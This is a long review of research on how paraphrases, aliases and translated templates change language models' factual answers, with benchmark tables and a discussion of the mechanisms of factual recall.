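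Larger models and reasoning models show less of an advantage when a test searches for paraphrases that cause errors. In *Hallucination-R1*, a single paraphrase of a SimpleQuestions item caused an error in 34.6% of cases for Qwen2.5-32B and 40.1% for Qwen2.5-3B. On PopQA, a set of questions about more and less popular entities, the rates were 38.1% for the larger model and 37.6% for the smaller one. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the same base as DeepSeek-V3, had a slightly lower error rate than DeepSeek-V3 on SimpleQuestions (38.1% against 39.8%) but a higher one on PopQA (49.8% against 46.3%).

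These rates cover only questions that a model first answered correctly, so larger models are tested on a harder set, which may hide some of the benefit of size. But Faghih and colleagues' loss rates also cover only such questions, and on TruthfulQA they still fell from 27.1% for the smallest Qwen-3 model to 10.7% for the largest. The results probably disagree because the paraphrases differ. Larger models seem to handle ordinary rewordings better, but their advantage on deliberately difficult ones is much smaller.

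### Multiple-choice questions

In a multiple-choice test, the model picks from a list instead of writing an answer. It has no option to abstain, and two answers match only if they are the same choice. Choi tested ten models on RoParQ in this format. The table gives accuracy and the XParaCon score, which rises by one point each time the average standard deviation across wordings halves.

| Model | General knowledge: accuracy | XParaCon | Mathematics: accuracy | XParaCon |
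|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.1% | 2.186 | 73.8% | 1.924 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86.9% | 3.219 | 86.3% | 3.114 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 88.2% | 3.272 | 93.4% | 3.762 |
| Mistral-7B | 69.7% | 2.663 | 34.4% | 2.728 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 85.5% | 3.121 | 89.9% | 3.435 |
| Qwen3-4B | 80.2% | 2.848 | 94.2% | 4.489 |
| Qwen3-30B | 86.6% | 3.136 | 93.5% | 4.034 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.0% | 3.378 | 91.5% | 4.405 |
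| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.6% | 3.428 | 95.9% | 5.164 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 86.1% | 3.339 | 94.1% | 4.195 |

The best general-knowledge score, 3.428 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, corresponds to an average standard deviation of about 0.09. The model would get this average if it were always right under two wordings and always wrong under the third on between a sixth and a fifth of the questions, and perfectly stable on the rest. In reality, the instability is probably spread more thinly over more questions.

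Larger models generally scored higher, but with diminishing returns and some exceptions. Llama-3.1's general-knowledge score rose by one point from 8B to 70B parameters, but by only 0.05 from 70B to 405B. In mathematics, Qwen3-4B scored higher than the much larger Qwen3-30B. Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1 also both scored higher in mathematics than Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, although Choi describes Gemini as the second most robust model in that subject.

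The rankings of the two proprietary models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, may be less reliable because these models wrote the paraphrases. Each answered one of its own wordings of every question, and a model may interpret its own phrasing more easily. Because of how Choi selected the questions, the scores are also a poor measure of how often rewording matters on an ordinary multiple-choice test. They are more useful for comparing models other than Llama-3.1-8B with one another.

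### Models released since mid-2025

GPT-5, released in August 2025, seems to be the newest flagship model with published rates of changed factual answers under paraphrase. *Hallucination-R1* tested it with deliberately difficult paraphrases. Of the PopQA questions GPT-5 had first answered correctly, it got 8.3% wrong when given a single paraphrase and 17.6% wrong on at least one of five paraphrases. On TruthfulQA the rates were 6.2% and 14.6%. GPT-5 was far more stable than the other models in the study. DeepSeek-V3's single-paraphrase rates, for example, were 46.3% on PopQA and 41.7% on TruthfulQA.

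GPT-5's error rate also fell least when the search was weaker. With the generator half the size, Qwen2.5-3B's single-paraphrase error rate on SimpleQuestions fell by nearly 10 points, but GPT-5's fell only from 9.9% to 9.8%. GPT-5's remaining failures may therefore have less to do with clever wording than with questions it answers unreliably anyway, or with mistakes by the judge. Repeating the original question several times would help to distinguish these causes.

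The available studies of later flagship models measure consistency only indirectly. *Intelligent Multimodal Retrieval and Reasoning for Geospatial Knowledge Discovery* (2026) reports correctness scores on reworded questions about a catalogue of geospatial resources. GPT-5.5 scored 77, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 74 and the older GPT-4o scored 68. These scores are averages over the new wordings, so they do not show how many individual answers changed. Claude Opus 4.7 also drafted the paraphrases, which may have favoured it.

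Recent models sometimes give inconsistent answers even when the question is not reworded. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) collected ten responses to each of 270 prompts and used entailment to decide whether they agreed. The share of prompts with consistent responses was 97.4% for Llama 4, 97.0% for GPT-5.5, 94.4% for Gemini 3.1, 92.2% for Claude 4.7 and 89.6% for Qwen 3. In one inconsistent case, Claude 4.7 was asked whether HTTPS makes a website safe. One response listed encryption and domain validation as the two guarantees of HTTPS, while another described encryption as the only one.

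*Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) measures the consistency of answers to questions about H5N1 bird flu. The researchers asked each question 30 times in identical form and also in five reworded versions. The reworded versions are different chain-of-thought prompts, so they vary the reasoning instructions as well as the question. The score is an average similarity in meaning, so two long answers could score highly and still disagree about a single number.

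The closest evidence on recent open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, comes from small versions of Qwen 3.5. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) asked each model 1,500 factual questions in two wordings each. The 2B model was right under both wordings on 6.5% of the questions, the 4B model on 16.1% and the 9B model on 19.1%. They did this to find facts that each model could state reliably before testing how it responds to false corrections. Without the accuracy under each single wording, we can't tell how often the models failed on the other questions because of the wording and how often because they didn't know the answer. Faulty items may also have lowered the figures, since a later audit of 690 items from the main experiments kept only 457.

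No comparable rates appear to be available for GPT-6, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, or Gemini 4 as of early October 2026, although some may exist in less well-known work. Higher accuracy leaves less room for inconsistency, so these models may well change fewer answers than GPT-4.1 on the same questions. The size of any improvement is unknown and could be small on questions that are still hard for them.

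## Which facts and names are most sensitive to wording

A benchmark's average consistency combines questions that a model answers very consistently with others where most rewordings change its answer. On ParaRel, Elazar and colleagues found that BERT-large gave the same answer to 92% of pairs of wordings for the relation "capital-of", but to only 44% for "owned-by". Consistency on a single relation also varied between models, ranging from 52% to 90% for "original-language", which asks what language a work such as a film was made in.

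Consistency still varies between relations for the LLaMA models, but less than for BERT-large. In tests by Hagström and colleagues, the standard deviation of consistency across relations was 0.23 for BERT-large, 0.18 for LLaMA-7B and 0.16 for LLaMA-65B.

### Why some relations are steadier than others

Accuracy accounts for part of the variation in consistency. Elazar and colleagues report a strong correlation between the two for every model, from 0.67 for RoBERTa-base to 0.82 for BERT-large. Some of this correlation is automatic, since two correct answers must match when a relation has only one answer. Even a correlation of 0.82 leaves about a third of the variance unexplained.

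Models may also answer more consistently when a question has few plausible answers. Rabinovich, Ackerman and colleagues (2023) propose this explanation in *Predicting Question-Answering Performance of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*, based on their tests of five models on PopQA-TP. This dataset adds 3 to 10 hand-written paraphrases of each of the 14,267 questions in PopQA, which cover 16 relations. For example, "What is Stevie Cameron's occupation?" becomes "What job does Stevie Cameron do?" The models were relatively consistent on questions about capitals, colours, countries, religions and sports, which have few possible answers.

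A simple calculation shows when a short list would matter. Suppose a model knows a share K of the facts and always answers those correctly. On the rest it guesses afresh for each wording, choosing answer a with probability pₐ. Its pairwise consistency is then

c = K + (1 − K) ∑ pₐ².

With K = 0.2 and guesses spread evenly over 100 authors, c is about 0.21. With five equally likely answers, it is only 0.36. But if 90% of the guesses are one answer and 10% are another, c rises to 0.86. The number of possible answers therefore matters less than how unevenly the guesses are spread among them.

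On religion questions in PopQA-TP, the models had relatively low accuracy but high consistency. A model that answered "Christianity" almost every time would produce this pattern. The result also suggests that vague questions don't always produce unstable answers. PopQA asks for the religion of people, but also of Boston College, the Swedes and the Bourbon Restoration, and some of those questions are unclear.

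The scoring method may exaggerate the advantage of short lists. Rabinovich and colleagues define consistency as the average cosine similarity between the vectors of the answers, and two different colours probably have more similar vectors than the names of two unrelated authors. Wordier answers also score lower ("politician" and "german politician" score 0.70). This may be one reason why GPT-NeoX and MPT-Instruct2, the two models with the decoder-only design of most current chat models, were less consistent than the other three despite being more accurate. Both often wrote several sentences, and the researchers kept only the first. List length cannot explain why consistency on ParaRel's "original-language" ranged from 52% to 90% across models, because every model chose from the same list of languages.

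Models are more consistent when the answer appears in the subject's name, as with the Nokia N9, but this overlap doesn't explain the contrast between "capital-of" and "owned-by". Hagström and colleagues list "owned-by" among nine relations in which more than a fifth of the items have such an overlap, yet BERT-large's consistency on it was only 44%.

How much the relation word matters seems to depend on how strongly the subject suggests the answer. *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (Semenov and Sennrich, 2025) examines MLAMA, a version of LAMA in 53 languages whose creators translated the templates and the names separately. In Czech, this turned "capital" into "kapitál", the financial term. Given a capital city, Llama-2-7B still ranked the right country first in 79% of cases, and a correct translation raised this only to 83%. Given the country,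 it ranked the right city first in 52% of cases with the wrong word and 89% with the right one.

A city's name may suggest its country however the sentence is worded, whereas a country's name suggests many things besides its capital. That could also explain BERT-large's 92%, because Elazar and colleagues' example template for "capital of" gives the city and leaves the country blank. But a company's name may suggest former owners, partners and competitors as well as its present owner. These accuracy figures support the explanation only indirectly, because they come from a single relation and its reverse.

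### Popular and obscure subjects

PopQA measures a subject's popularity by the average monthly views of its Wikipedia page, which range from 2 to more than 15 million. Page views are easy to obtain. The main alternative is to count how often the training text mentions the subject. This count more closely reflects what the model learned from, but researchers can make it only if the developers have released the text. It also requires an entity linker, a program that works out which person, place or thing each name refers to.

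A subject's popularity and a fact's frequency in the training text both predict accuracy. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) traces this finding to work from 2023. Mallen and colleagues, who built PopQA, showed that models struggle with less popular subjects, and Kandpal and colleagues showed that models are less likely to answer correctly when a fact is rare in the training text.

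The effect of a subject's popularity on consistency is less clear, and published comparisons of paraphrase consistency between popular and obscure subjects seem to be rare. PopQA-TP could support a direct comparison because it contains both page views and paraphrases. Rabinovich and colleagues use popularity and consistency as separate predictors of whether an answer is correct, which doesn't show whether consistency falls for obscure subjects. *Investigating Context-Faithfulness in Large Language Models* (2024) also rewords PopQA's templates and groups a model's answers by agreement, but it does so to estimate how firmly the model has memorized a fact.

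If consistency does fall for obscure subjects, the model may never have learned the facts and so guess differently each time, or it may have learned them but produce them only under some wordings. Measuring how many questions it answers correctly under at least one wording can help separate these cases. Suppose a model correctly answers 60% of questions about popular subjects and 20% of those about obscure subjects under a single wording. If counting a correct answer under any of eight wordings raises these figures to 70% and 25%, the model probably hasn't learned most of the obscure facts. If the figure for obscure subjects rises to 60% instead, the model seems to have learned most of those facts but to have trouble producing them. The test works best on relations with many possible answers, such as a book's author, because lucky guesses are rarer.

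Obscure facts may be somewhat harder to elicit. When questions were reworded, GPT-4.1 lost a larger share of its correct answers on SimpleQA, which covers mostly obscure facts, than on TruthfulQA. But the two benchmarks differ in many other ways.

### Other names for the same subject

Nishida and colleagues keep the fact and the question template fixed and change only the subject's name. Their dataset, RedirectQA, takes its names from Wikipedia redirects, which forward readers from one title to another. For example, "NYT" redirects to the article "The New York Times". Wikipedia labels many redirects by type, and it labels "NYT" as an initialism.

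Some redirects lead to a related subject rather than from an alternative name, as when the title of a book leads to the article on its author. Nishida and colleagues therefore selected 33 redirect categories that clearly describe variant names and sorted them into three groups. They also removed aliases that match the main English label of another Wikidata entry. The finished dataset covers 14,672 facts and 15,888 pairs, each with an article title (the canonical name) and an alias.

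| Group of aliases | Pairs | Examples | Consistency across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative names and abbreviations | 8,667 | Stevland Hardaway Judkins for Stevie Wonder | Lowest |
| Typical errors | 2,884 | Christian Ronaldo for Cristiano Ronaldo | Usually in between |
| Spelling variants | 4,928 | Nicolas Sarközy for Nicolas Sarkozy | Highest |

The counts add up to more than 15,888 because an alias can belong to several groups.

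The researchers tested 13 models, from the small Pythia-410M to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They measured correctness consistency, which compares only whether the answers in a pair are right or wrong, and split the pairs by whether the model was right under the canonical name. This split prevents a model that knows very little from appearing consistent just because it gets every answer wrong.

All the models, including GPT-4o-mini and the two instruction-tuned open models, Qwen 3 30B and Llama 3.1 8B, switched between right and wrong answers on some pairs. Within several families, larger models tended to be more consistent, with exceptions. The study tested no models newer than 2025, so it doesn't show how today's frontier models handle aliases.

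A preliminary experiment shows the size of the effect for one model. Nishida and colleagues added Wikipedia aliases to PopQA and tested Pythia-12B on 14,489 pairs:

| | Right under the canonical name | Wrong under the canonical name |
|---|---|---|
| Right under the alias | 4,285 | 608 |
| Wrong under the alias | 2,821 | 6,775 |

Replacing a subject's canonical name with an alias changed whether Pythia-12B answered correctly in 23.7% of pairs. Most of these changes were from right to wrong, whereas gains and losses often nearly cancelled for the paraphrases in the earlier chat-model results. Pythia-12B was right in 49.0% of pairs under the canonical name and 33.8% under the alias. It got 39.7% of the pairs it had answered correctly under the canonical name wrong under the alias. The 14,489 pairs come from only 4,292 facts, so subjects with many names have more influence on these figures.

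Initialisms were especially difficult, while long versions of a name tended to cause fewer changes. Nishida and colleagues suggest that some long names preserve words that help the model recall the fact. A sports club's full name might include the word "football", which answers a question about its sport. An initialism removes such clues and is often ambiguous. Checking aliases against the main labels of other entries doesn't rule out every other organisation with the same initials. The study doesn't test which of these reasons matters most.

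Models sometimes answer correctly only when a question uses an alias instead of the canonical name. Pythia-12B answered baseball when asked what sport José García Castro plays, but correctly answered soccer when the question called him "Pepillo II". Nishida and colleagues conclude that Wikipedia's article title is not necessarily the name through which a model most reliably finds a fact. In the preliminary experiment, 608 pairs followed this pattern, or 8.2% of those the model got wrong under the canonical name. A test using only article titles would count all of these facts as unknown. Some of the correct answers must be luck, though, because soccer is a good guess for almost any athlete with a Spanish nickname.

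To check that the results did not depend on one template, the researchers repeated the analysis with GPT-4o's paraphrase of each question. Accuracy sometimes changed, but the differences between models and between groups of aliases stayed largely the same.

### Knowing that two names belong together

An alias test demands more of a model than a paraphrase test does. To see that "passed away" and "died" ask the same thing, a model needs only ordinary English. To give the same answer for David Guetta and Jack Back, it must also know that Jack Back is a pseudonym of Guetta's. Pythia-12B called Guetta a DJ and Jack Back an actor. If it had never learned about the pseudonym, the second answer shows a gap in its knowledge of names and says little about how reliably it recalls Guetta's occupation. (Philosophers discuss the human version of this case in puzzles about belief.)

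The natural control is to ask the model directly whether two names refer to the same entity. Nishida and colleagues gave Pythia-12B yes/no questions such as "Is NYT an initialism for The New York Times?" For each true pair they made two false ones, one by replacing a random character in a name and the other by substituting a similar but distinct entity. They averaged the accuracy on true and false pairs, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%.

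Pythia-12B scored 52.2%. It answered yes to 33.4% of the true pairs and to 28.9% of the false ones, so its replies barely distinguished them. The results by type of alias are stranger:

| Type of alias | True pairs to which Pythia-12B answered yes |
|---|---|
| Alternative names and abbreviations | 38.6% |
| Spelling variants | 30.5% |
| Typical errors | 21.2% |
| Initialisms | 49.5% |
| Long names | 46.1% |

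The model was less likely to confirm that two names referred to the same entity when they were spelling variants than when they were alternative names, although spelling changes affected its factual answers least. It also recognised initialisms about as often as long names, although it handled the two differently in the main test. Nishida and colleagues conclude that this control cannot by itself explain the differences between categories.

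One reason may be that the control is a poor measure of what the model knows. Pythia-12B has no instruction tuning, and it answered "no" to most questions of either kind. Some of the false pairs are also doubtful. When the question is whether a name with one wrong character is a misspelling of the original, "no" is arguably the wrong answer.

A stronger version would use a model that answers such questions well, and would apply the control to each pair separately. The researcher could first ask an open question, such as what "NYT" stands for, and then calculate the flip rate only for the aliases the model identified correctly. Those flips would be much closer to the inconsistencies that a paraphrase test finds, while flips on the other aliases could mean only that the model can't identify the name.

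### Frequent subjects with rare names

If a model learned facts separately for each name, its accuracy on questions that use an alias should depend only on how often that alias appears in the training text. Nishida and colleagues tested this on ten models with public training data. They counted how often each subject appears in the text under any name, and how often it appears under the name used in the question.

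A subject's total mentions and the mentions of the particular name are related, so the researchers calculated partial correlations, which measure how strongly one count goes with accuracy after removing the linear effect of the other. For Pythia-12B under aliases, the partial correlation was 0.146 for total mentions and 0.064 for mentions of the particular name. Under canonical names, the figures were 0.148 and −0.009. Text that uses one name therefore seems to help the model answer questions that use another. A model may still have read a great deal about a subject and fail when the question uses an unfamiliar name, in which case the fact may be hard to elicit rather than unknown.

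The correlations are weak, however. A value of 0.146 corresponds to only about 2% of the remaining variance in accuracy. The Pythia analysis also covers 4,284 of the dataset's 30,560 combinations of fact and name, because the linker had to find each name in the text at least once. The relative importance of the two counts varies by model. For OLMo 2 32B under aliases, the count for the particular name correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.114) than the subject's total mentions did (0.065).

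### Name order and grammatical endings

English templates can usually take any name without changes. In many other languages, the verb must agree with the subject, or the answer must take a case ending. MLAMA's Russian template for "was born", for example, has a masculine verb even when the subject is a woman, such as the mathematician Sofya Kovalevskaya.

Semenov and Sennrich compared such templates with translations of whole sentences in nine languages. For the four Slavic languages, they also had ChatGPT translate the sentences using the names in Wikidata. Llama-2-7B then ranked each correct answer against up to 50 others of the same type. The table shows how often it ranked the correct answer first.

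| Language | Template | Google Translate | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 51.2% | 58.6% | 54.5% |
| Czech | 57.9% | 67.0% | 61.5% |
| Ukrainian | 48.8% | 52.5% | 49.2% |
| Croatian | 70.7% | 70.4% | 65.3% |
| Spanish | 72.5% | 72.5% | – |
| Danish | 56.8% | 64.0% | – |
| Vietnamese | 58.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Indonesian | 54.7% | 78.6% | – |
| Chinese | 2.0% | 5.9% | – |

Better grammar explains only part of the gains. Google Translate sometimes gave the model information missing from the template, such as that a title belongs to a film. In Vietnamese and Indonesian, which have little inflection, most of the improvement came from more appropriate translations of the relation. ChatGPT's versions, which kept the prescribed names, brought smaller gains in three Slavic languages and a loss in Croatian.

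In the Slavic languages, Llama-2-7B ranked the correctly inflected form of the right answer an average of 6 to 9 places above the dictionary form, even after the faulty templates. A test that accepts only the dictionary form will therefore underestimate the model's factual knowledge.

Whether a person's surname comes first or last seems to matter less. Russian Wikidata lists people with the surname first, as in "Tolstoi, Lev Nikolaevich", while Google Translate usually put the surname last. Scores were 1 to 6 percentage points higher with the more natural order, depending on the relation, but Semenov and Sennrich do not consider the effect significant. Other parts of the sentence often changed at the same time, so the gains may not come from name order alone. The study also compares only overall scores, so it does not show how many individual answers changed in each direction.

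## Why a change of wording changes the answer

A model may change its answer because two answers were almost equally likely, because it stored the fact together with the text around it, or because the new wording fails to trigger retrieval of a fact it has stored. A single changed answer could involve all three. Some explanations are supported by experiments in which researchers changed one thing in the training or inside the network and the answer changed with it, while others rest on correlations or are still conjecture.

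### Nearly tied answers

In the DirectX example, BERT's answer switched from Intel to Microsoft when "is developed by" was changed to "is created by". Intel's log probability was about 1.2 higher than Microsoft's with the first wording and slightly lower with the second.

Suppose that one answer leads its closest rival by m on average, and that each wording shifts this lead by a random amount with standard deviation s. If the shifts follow a normal distribution, a given wording reverses the lead with probability

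p = Φ(−m/s),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two wordings with independent shifts give different answers with probability 2p(1 − p).

| Average lead | Chance that a wording reverses it | Chance that two wordings disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| s/2 | 31% | 43% |
| s | 16% | 27% |
| 2s | 2% | 4% |

This model is only an illustration, and its rates are not measured, but it fits several results from earlier sections. When a language model has learned a fact well, its answer should have a large lead and rarely change. Failures should cluster on questions with small leads, as GPT-5's seemed to. Even very light edits should change some answers, and Elazar and colleagues found that BERT-large gave different answers in 21% of pairs of templates that had the same wording and grammatical structure between subject and object and differed only in features such as tense or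 word order. The other explanations could also produce these patterns.

A direct test would record the top answer's lead in probability over the second under the original wording, then check whether paraphrasing changes the answer more often when that lead is small. This would be simple with an open-weight model, but no published study seems to have done it.

*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested 31 models on prompts that contradict a fact the model has memorised. Changing only the phrasing of the question changed how often a model gave the memorised answer by up to 95 percentage points, though the typical effect was smaller. The prompt supplied one of the competing answers, so the figure may not apply when both come from memory.

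A researcher could also test the assumption that the shifts are random by putting the results in a grid with a row for each fact and a column for each wording. If near-ties cause the changes, the failures should cluster in the rows for facts with small leads. If a wording is bad at triggering retrieval, failures should appear throughout its column.

### Facts stored with the text around them

A model can learn to reproduce a sentence without being able to answer a question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed this with invented biographies, which let them control all of the model's training data. They made up 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. Each biography had six sentences, one per attribute, and a program wrote each sentence from one of about 50 templates.

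The researchers trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on all the biographies. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people, to teach them the question format, and tested them on questions about the other half. The table shows how often the models' answers were exactly right.

| What the model read about each person | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One biography, attributes in a fixed order | 9.7% |
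| One biography, sentences shuffled once | 4.4% |
| The same six sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five differently worded biographies, fixed order | 41% |
| Five differently worded biographies, shuffled | 96.6% |

In the first case, the model had memorised the biographies almost perfectly. Given the preceding text, it could predict the first token of each attribute more than 99% of the time, but it could rarely answer a question that gave only the name. A model more than five times as large still had this problem after 1,350 passes through the data.

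To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read the attributes from the model's internal vectors as it processed a biography. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, the classifier could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until the model reached the word just before the employer's name. When the model had been trained on five varied and shuffled biographies per person, the classifier was nearly always right as soon as the model had read the person's name. The first model had apparently linked the employer to all the preceding text, including the birth date and university, while the second had linked it to the person.

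The researchers changed only the training text, so the finding is causal. Sentence order mattered as well as wording, since repeating the same sentences in new orders helped more than rewording them in a fixed order. The test didn't measure consistency, because it didn't ask for the same fact in several ways.

Varied biographies of some people also improved the model's answers about others whose biographies were not varied. When the researchers added five varied biographies for each of another 100,000 people, accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the text about them had not changed. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect. The model seems to have learned a general way of attaching facts to names, so variety elsewhere in the training text can help it recall even a fact that appears in only one form.

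Allen-Zhu and Li later found similar results using data on up to 20 million people and models of a billion parameters. They report that another group confirmed the findings on Llama-7B, which had already been trained on ordinary text. A BERT-like model did poorly regardless of how varied the text was, except on attributes made of single or independent words, such as dates. ParaRel accepts only single-token answers, so this weakness may matter less there.

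### Learning a fact and learning to retrieve it

The biography experiments varied how the training data presented the tested facts, so they can't fully separate storage from retrieval. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) kept the training on the tested facts identical and changed only what came before it.

In one experiment, two copies of Pythia-410M were trained on the same 1,000 invented capitals. The training text for one copy gave them only as statements ("The capital of A is B."), while the text for the other used five forms, including a question and an entry such as "Capital of A: B." Both copies were then trained on the same 1,000 new capitals, all given as statements. The table shows how often each copy produced the new capitals under different wordings.

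| Test wording | Statements only | Five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| I know that the capital of X is | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5% | 80.1% |
| The capital city of X is | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |

The first copy had learned the new capitals as well as the second by every measure the researchers tried. Under the trained wording, the right answer's lead over the strongest wrong answer did not differ detectably between the copies. Yet the first copy never produced a capital after "- Capital of X:", even with four times as much training on the facts. A secure lead under one wording therefore does not guarantee a lead under another, and random shifts around an average cannot explain these failures.

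The earlier training helped even when its facts were wrong. After training on countries paired with other countries' capitals, the model retrieved the new capitals in 68.1% of cases, averaged over the two wordings that begin with "capital of X" or "The capital of X" and end in a colon. The figure was 94.4% after earlier training on currencies and 1.2% after training on statements alone. The model had evidently learned how to respond to a form of request and could apply this to facts it learned later.

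The end of the prompt mattered most. In a related test with five kinds of fact, replacing the colon in the list form with "is" raised the first copy's accuracy on capitals from 0.2% to 81.4%. Across 16 wordings, accuracy was 2% when only the final word matched the training sentence, and 42%, 59% and 97% when the last two, three and four words matched. Adding 30 tokens of unrelated text at the start did not change which wordings worked.

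The experiment shows that a model can store a fact and fail to retrieve it under a new wording, but not how often this happens in models that people use. Small models trained on invented capitals are more fragile than a commercial chat model. "X's capital is" would be an easy wording for most models, because their training data contains many sentences like it. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is newer and larger than Pythia-410M, could use the list form in 60.3% of cases without the five-form training.

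### The steps of factual recall

All of these models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector for each token, called a hidden state, and updates it layer by layer. Components called attention heads move information between tokens. Jang and colleagues summarise an account of factual recall that they credit partly to a 2023 study by Geva and colleagues. Applied to "Anne Redpath passed away in", it has three steps:

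1. The network enriches the hidden state of the subject, "Anne Redpath", with things it has learned about her, such as that she was a painter, was Scottish and died in Edinburgh.
2. Information about the relation, "passed away in", moves to the last position in the prompt.
3. At that position, attention heads use the relation to extract the matching attribute from the subject's state, and the model outputs Edinburgh.

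Wording could interfere with each step. An unfamiliar name might bring up few attributes or the wrong ones, which would explain why Pythia-12B called David Guetta a DJ but called Jack Back, his alias, an actor. This is conjecture, because Nishida and colleagues did not look inside the model. Researchers have intervened inside the network to study the other two steps.

### A weak signal for the relation

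In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that represent what a prompt asks for. They converted the output of each attention head into the vocabulary words closest to it. For "The capital city of Japan is", some heads produced words that describe the task, such as "cities", and others produced the answer, "Tokyo".

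One study compared prompts that describe a task with prompts that give worked examples ("Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two styles shared an average of 73% of the task-describing attention heads across 17 tasks. Prompts that led to correct answers activated more of these heads, and more strongly, than prompts that led to wrong answers.

To test whether this correlation was causal, Yang and colleagues took the average activity of these heads under successful prompts, amplified it and inserted it into prompts that had failed. This fixed some of the failures, and more of the answer-producing heads then extracted the right answer. A weak signal for the relation therefore causes some errors. The explanation is only partial, because the heads accounted for between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task. The two styles also differ much more than two paraphrases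 of a question normally do.

Sometimes a prompt also activates the wrong relation. After the examples "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea", the model answered America for the Bluesmobile, a film car, when the intended answer was its maker, Dodge. The missile example fits both "made by" and "comes from", and ambiguous examples like it strengthened the attention heads for "comes from" and weakened those for "made by". BERT-large correctly gave Amsterdam when the prompt said Adriaan Pauw "was born in", but gave Madagascar when it said he "is native to". Something similar might explain this error, since "is native to" may suggest a country, but nobody seems to have checked.

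If different wordings mostly use the same components, differences in signal strength are a more likely explanation for the changed answers than a separate mechanism for each wording. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) provides some evidence that they do, from tasks in which models rate sentences. It traced which components and connections produced the rating, then reworded the instruction and traced them again. In one test with Qwen2.5-7B, the two sets of connections overlapped by 74.9%, compared with 65–70% when only the test items changed. Recalling a fact may work differently from rating a sentence.

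### The state just before the answer

Jang and colleagues ran the statement-only model on "- Capital of X:" and replaced the hidden state at the last position in the prompt, where the network reads out the answer, with the state from "The capital of X is". Accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%. The reverse replacement lowered it from 99.7% to 2.3%. Accuracy did not recover when they used a random state of the same size or replaced the state at the country's name instead.

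The inserted state could come from a prompt about a different fact. A state from a prompt about another country gave 95.1%, and one from a prompt about a currency gave 94.6%, so the state was not simply supplying the answer. A state from a prompt with no country still gave 73.4%, so part of the effect at that layer came from the final token itself. Two layers later, a state from a prompt with no country gave only 2%, while states from prompts that named a country still gave 70–78%.

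The researchers also compared the model's internal states for the two wordings at each layer. In the statement-only model, the states were similar in the first layer and diverged in later ones. They stayed much more similar in the model trained on five forms. Most of the difference that affected the answer lay along a single direction, and adding that direction to the state for the failing wording raised accuracy to 92.1%.

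The same state also matters during training. Jang and colleagues trained a model on ordinary statements while pushing its state before the answer towards the one produced by another form of request. When they tested the model without the push, its accuracy on "The capital of X:" was 94.3%, compared with 2.4% for training with no push and 10.0% for training with a push in a random direction. These interventions are the strongest causal evidence that wording can block access to a fact the model has learned, though Jang and colleagues caution that the interventions don't explain every failure of recall.

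Most evidence from models trained on ordinary text is behavioural. For example, Faghih and colleagues found that models often answer a question correctly under only some wordings. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) describes facts that models have encoded but cannot recall from a particular query. It reports that models can recognise the answer to a reversed question in a multiple-choice test when they cannot produce it.

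### Why similar states need not give similar answers

Elazar and colleagues examined hidden states in 2021, with a less clear result. They took the last-layer state at the blank for every combination of subject and template, then clustered the states. The clusters matched the templates better than they matched the subjects. For the relation "capital", for example, most of the states for "The capital of [X] is [Y]" were grouped together regardless of the country.

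The model's internal states appear to be grouped more by sentence than by fact, but this seems to explain little of the inconsistency. BERT-large is highly consistent on capitals despite this grouping. Across relations, the strength of the grouping had almost no correlation with consistency in any model except one version of BERT-large, where the correlation was about 0.4. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the distance between two states mostly reflects features of the sentence that don't affect the answer.

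The later results fit that suggestion. If a single direction largely determines whether the model retrieves the fact, the overall distance between two states may not show whether they lead to the same answer. Jang and colleagues also centred the states before comparing them, which normally removes whatever all prompts of one form have in common. That may be why similarity was associated with successful retrieval in their study but not in ParaRel.

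### Editing a fact and asking in new words

Researchers can also test whether two wordings share one stored fact by editing the fact using one wording and checking the answer to the other. If a researcher edits a model's parameters so that it completes "Anne Redpath died in" with "London", and it then also completes "Anne Redpath's life ended in" with "London", the two wordings probably draw on the same storage. If the second completion doesn't change, the wordings may use separate storage, or the edit may have added a new association without changing the old one.

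*User as Engram* (2026) describes a method that stores a fact separately for different wordings. It writes facts about a user into a table inside the model, and the last few tokens of the prompt determine which row the model reads. If a fact is written once, the model can retrieve it from a paraphrase only when the paraphrase ends in the same tokens, so the researchers write the fact again for each wording they expect. This limitation follows from the table's design and is not evidence about how ordinary transformers store facts.

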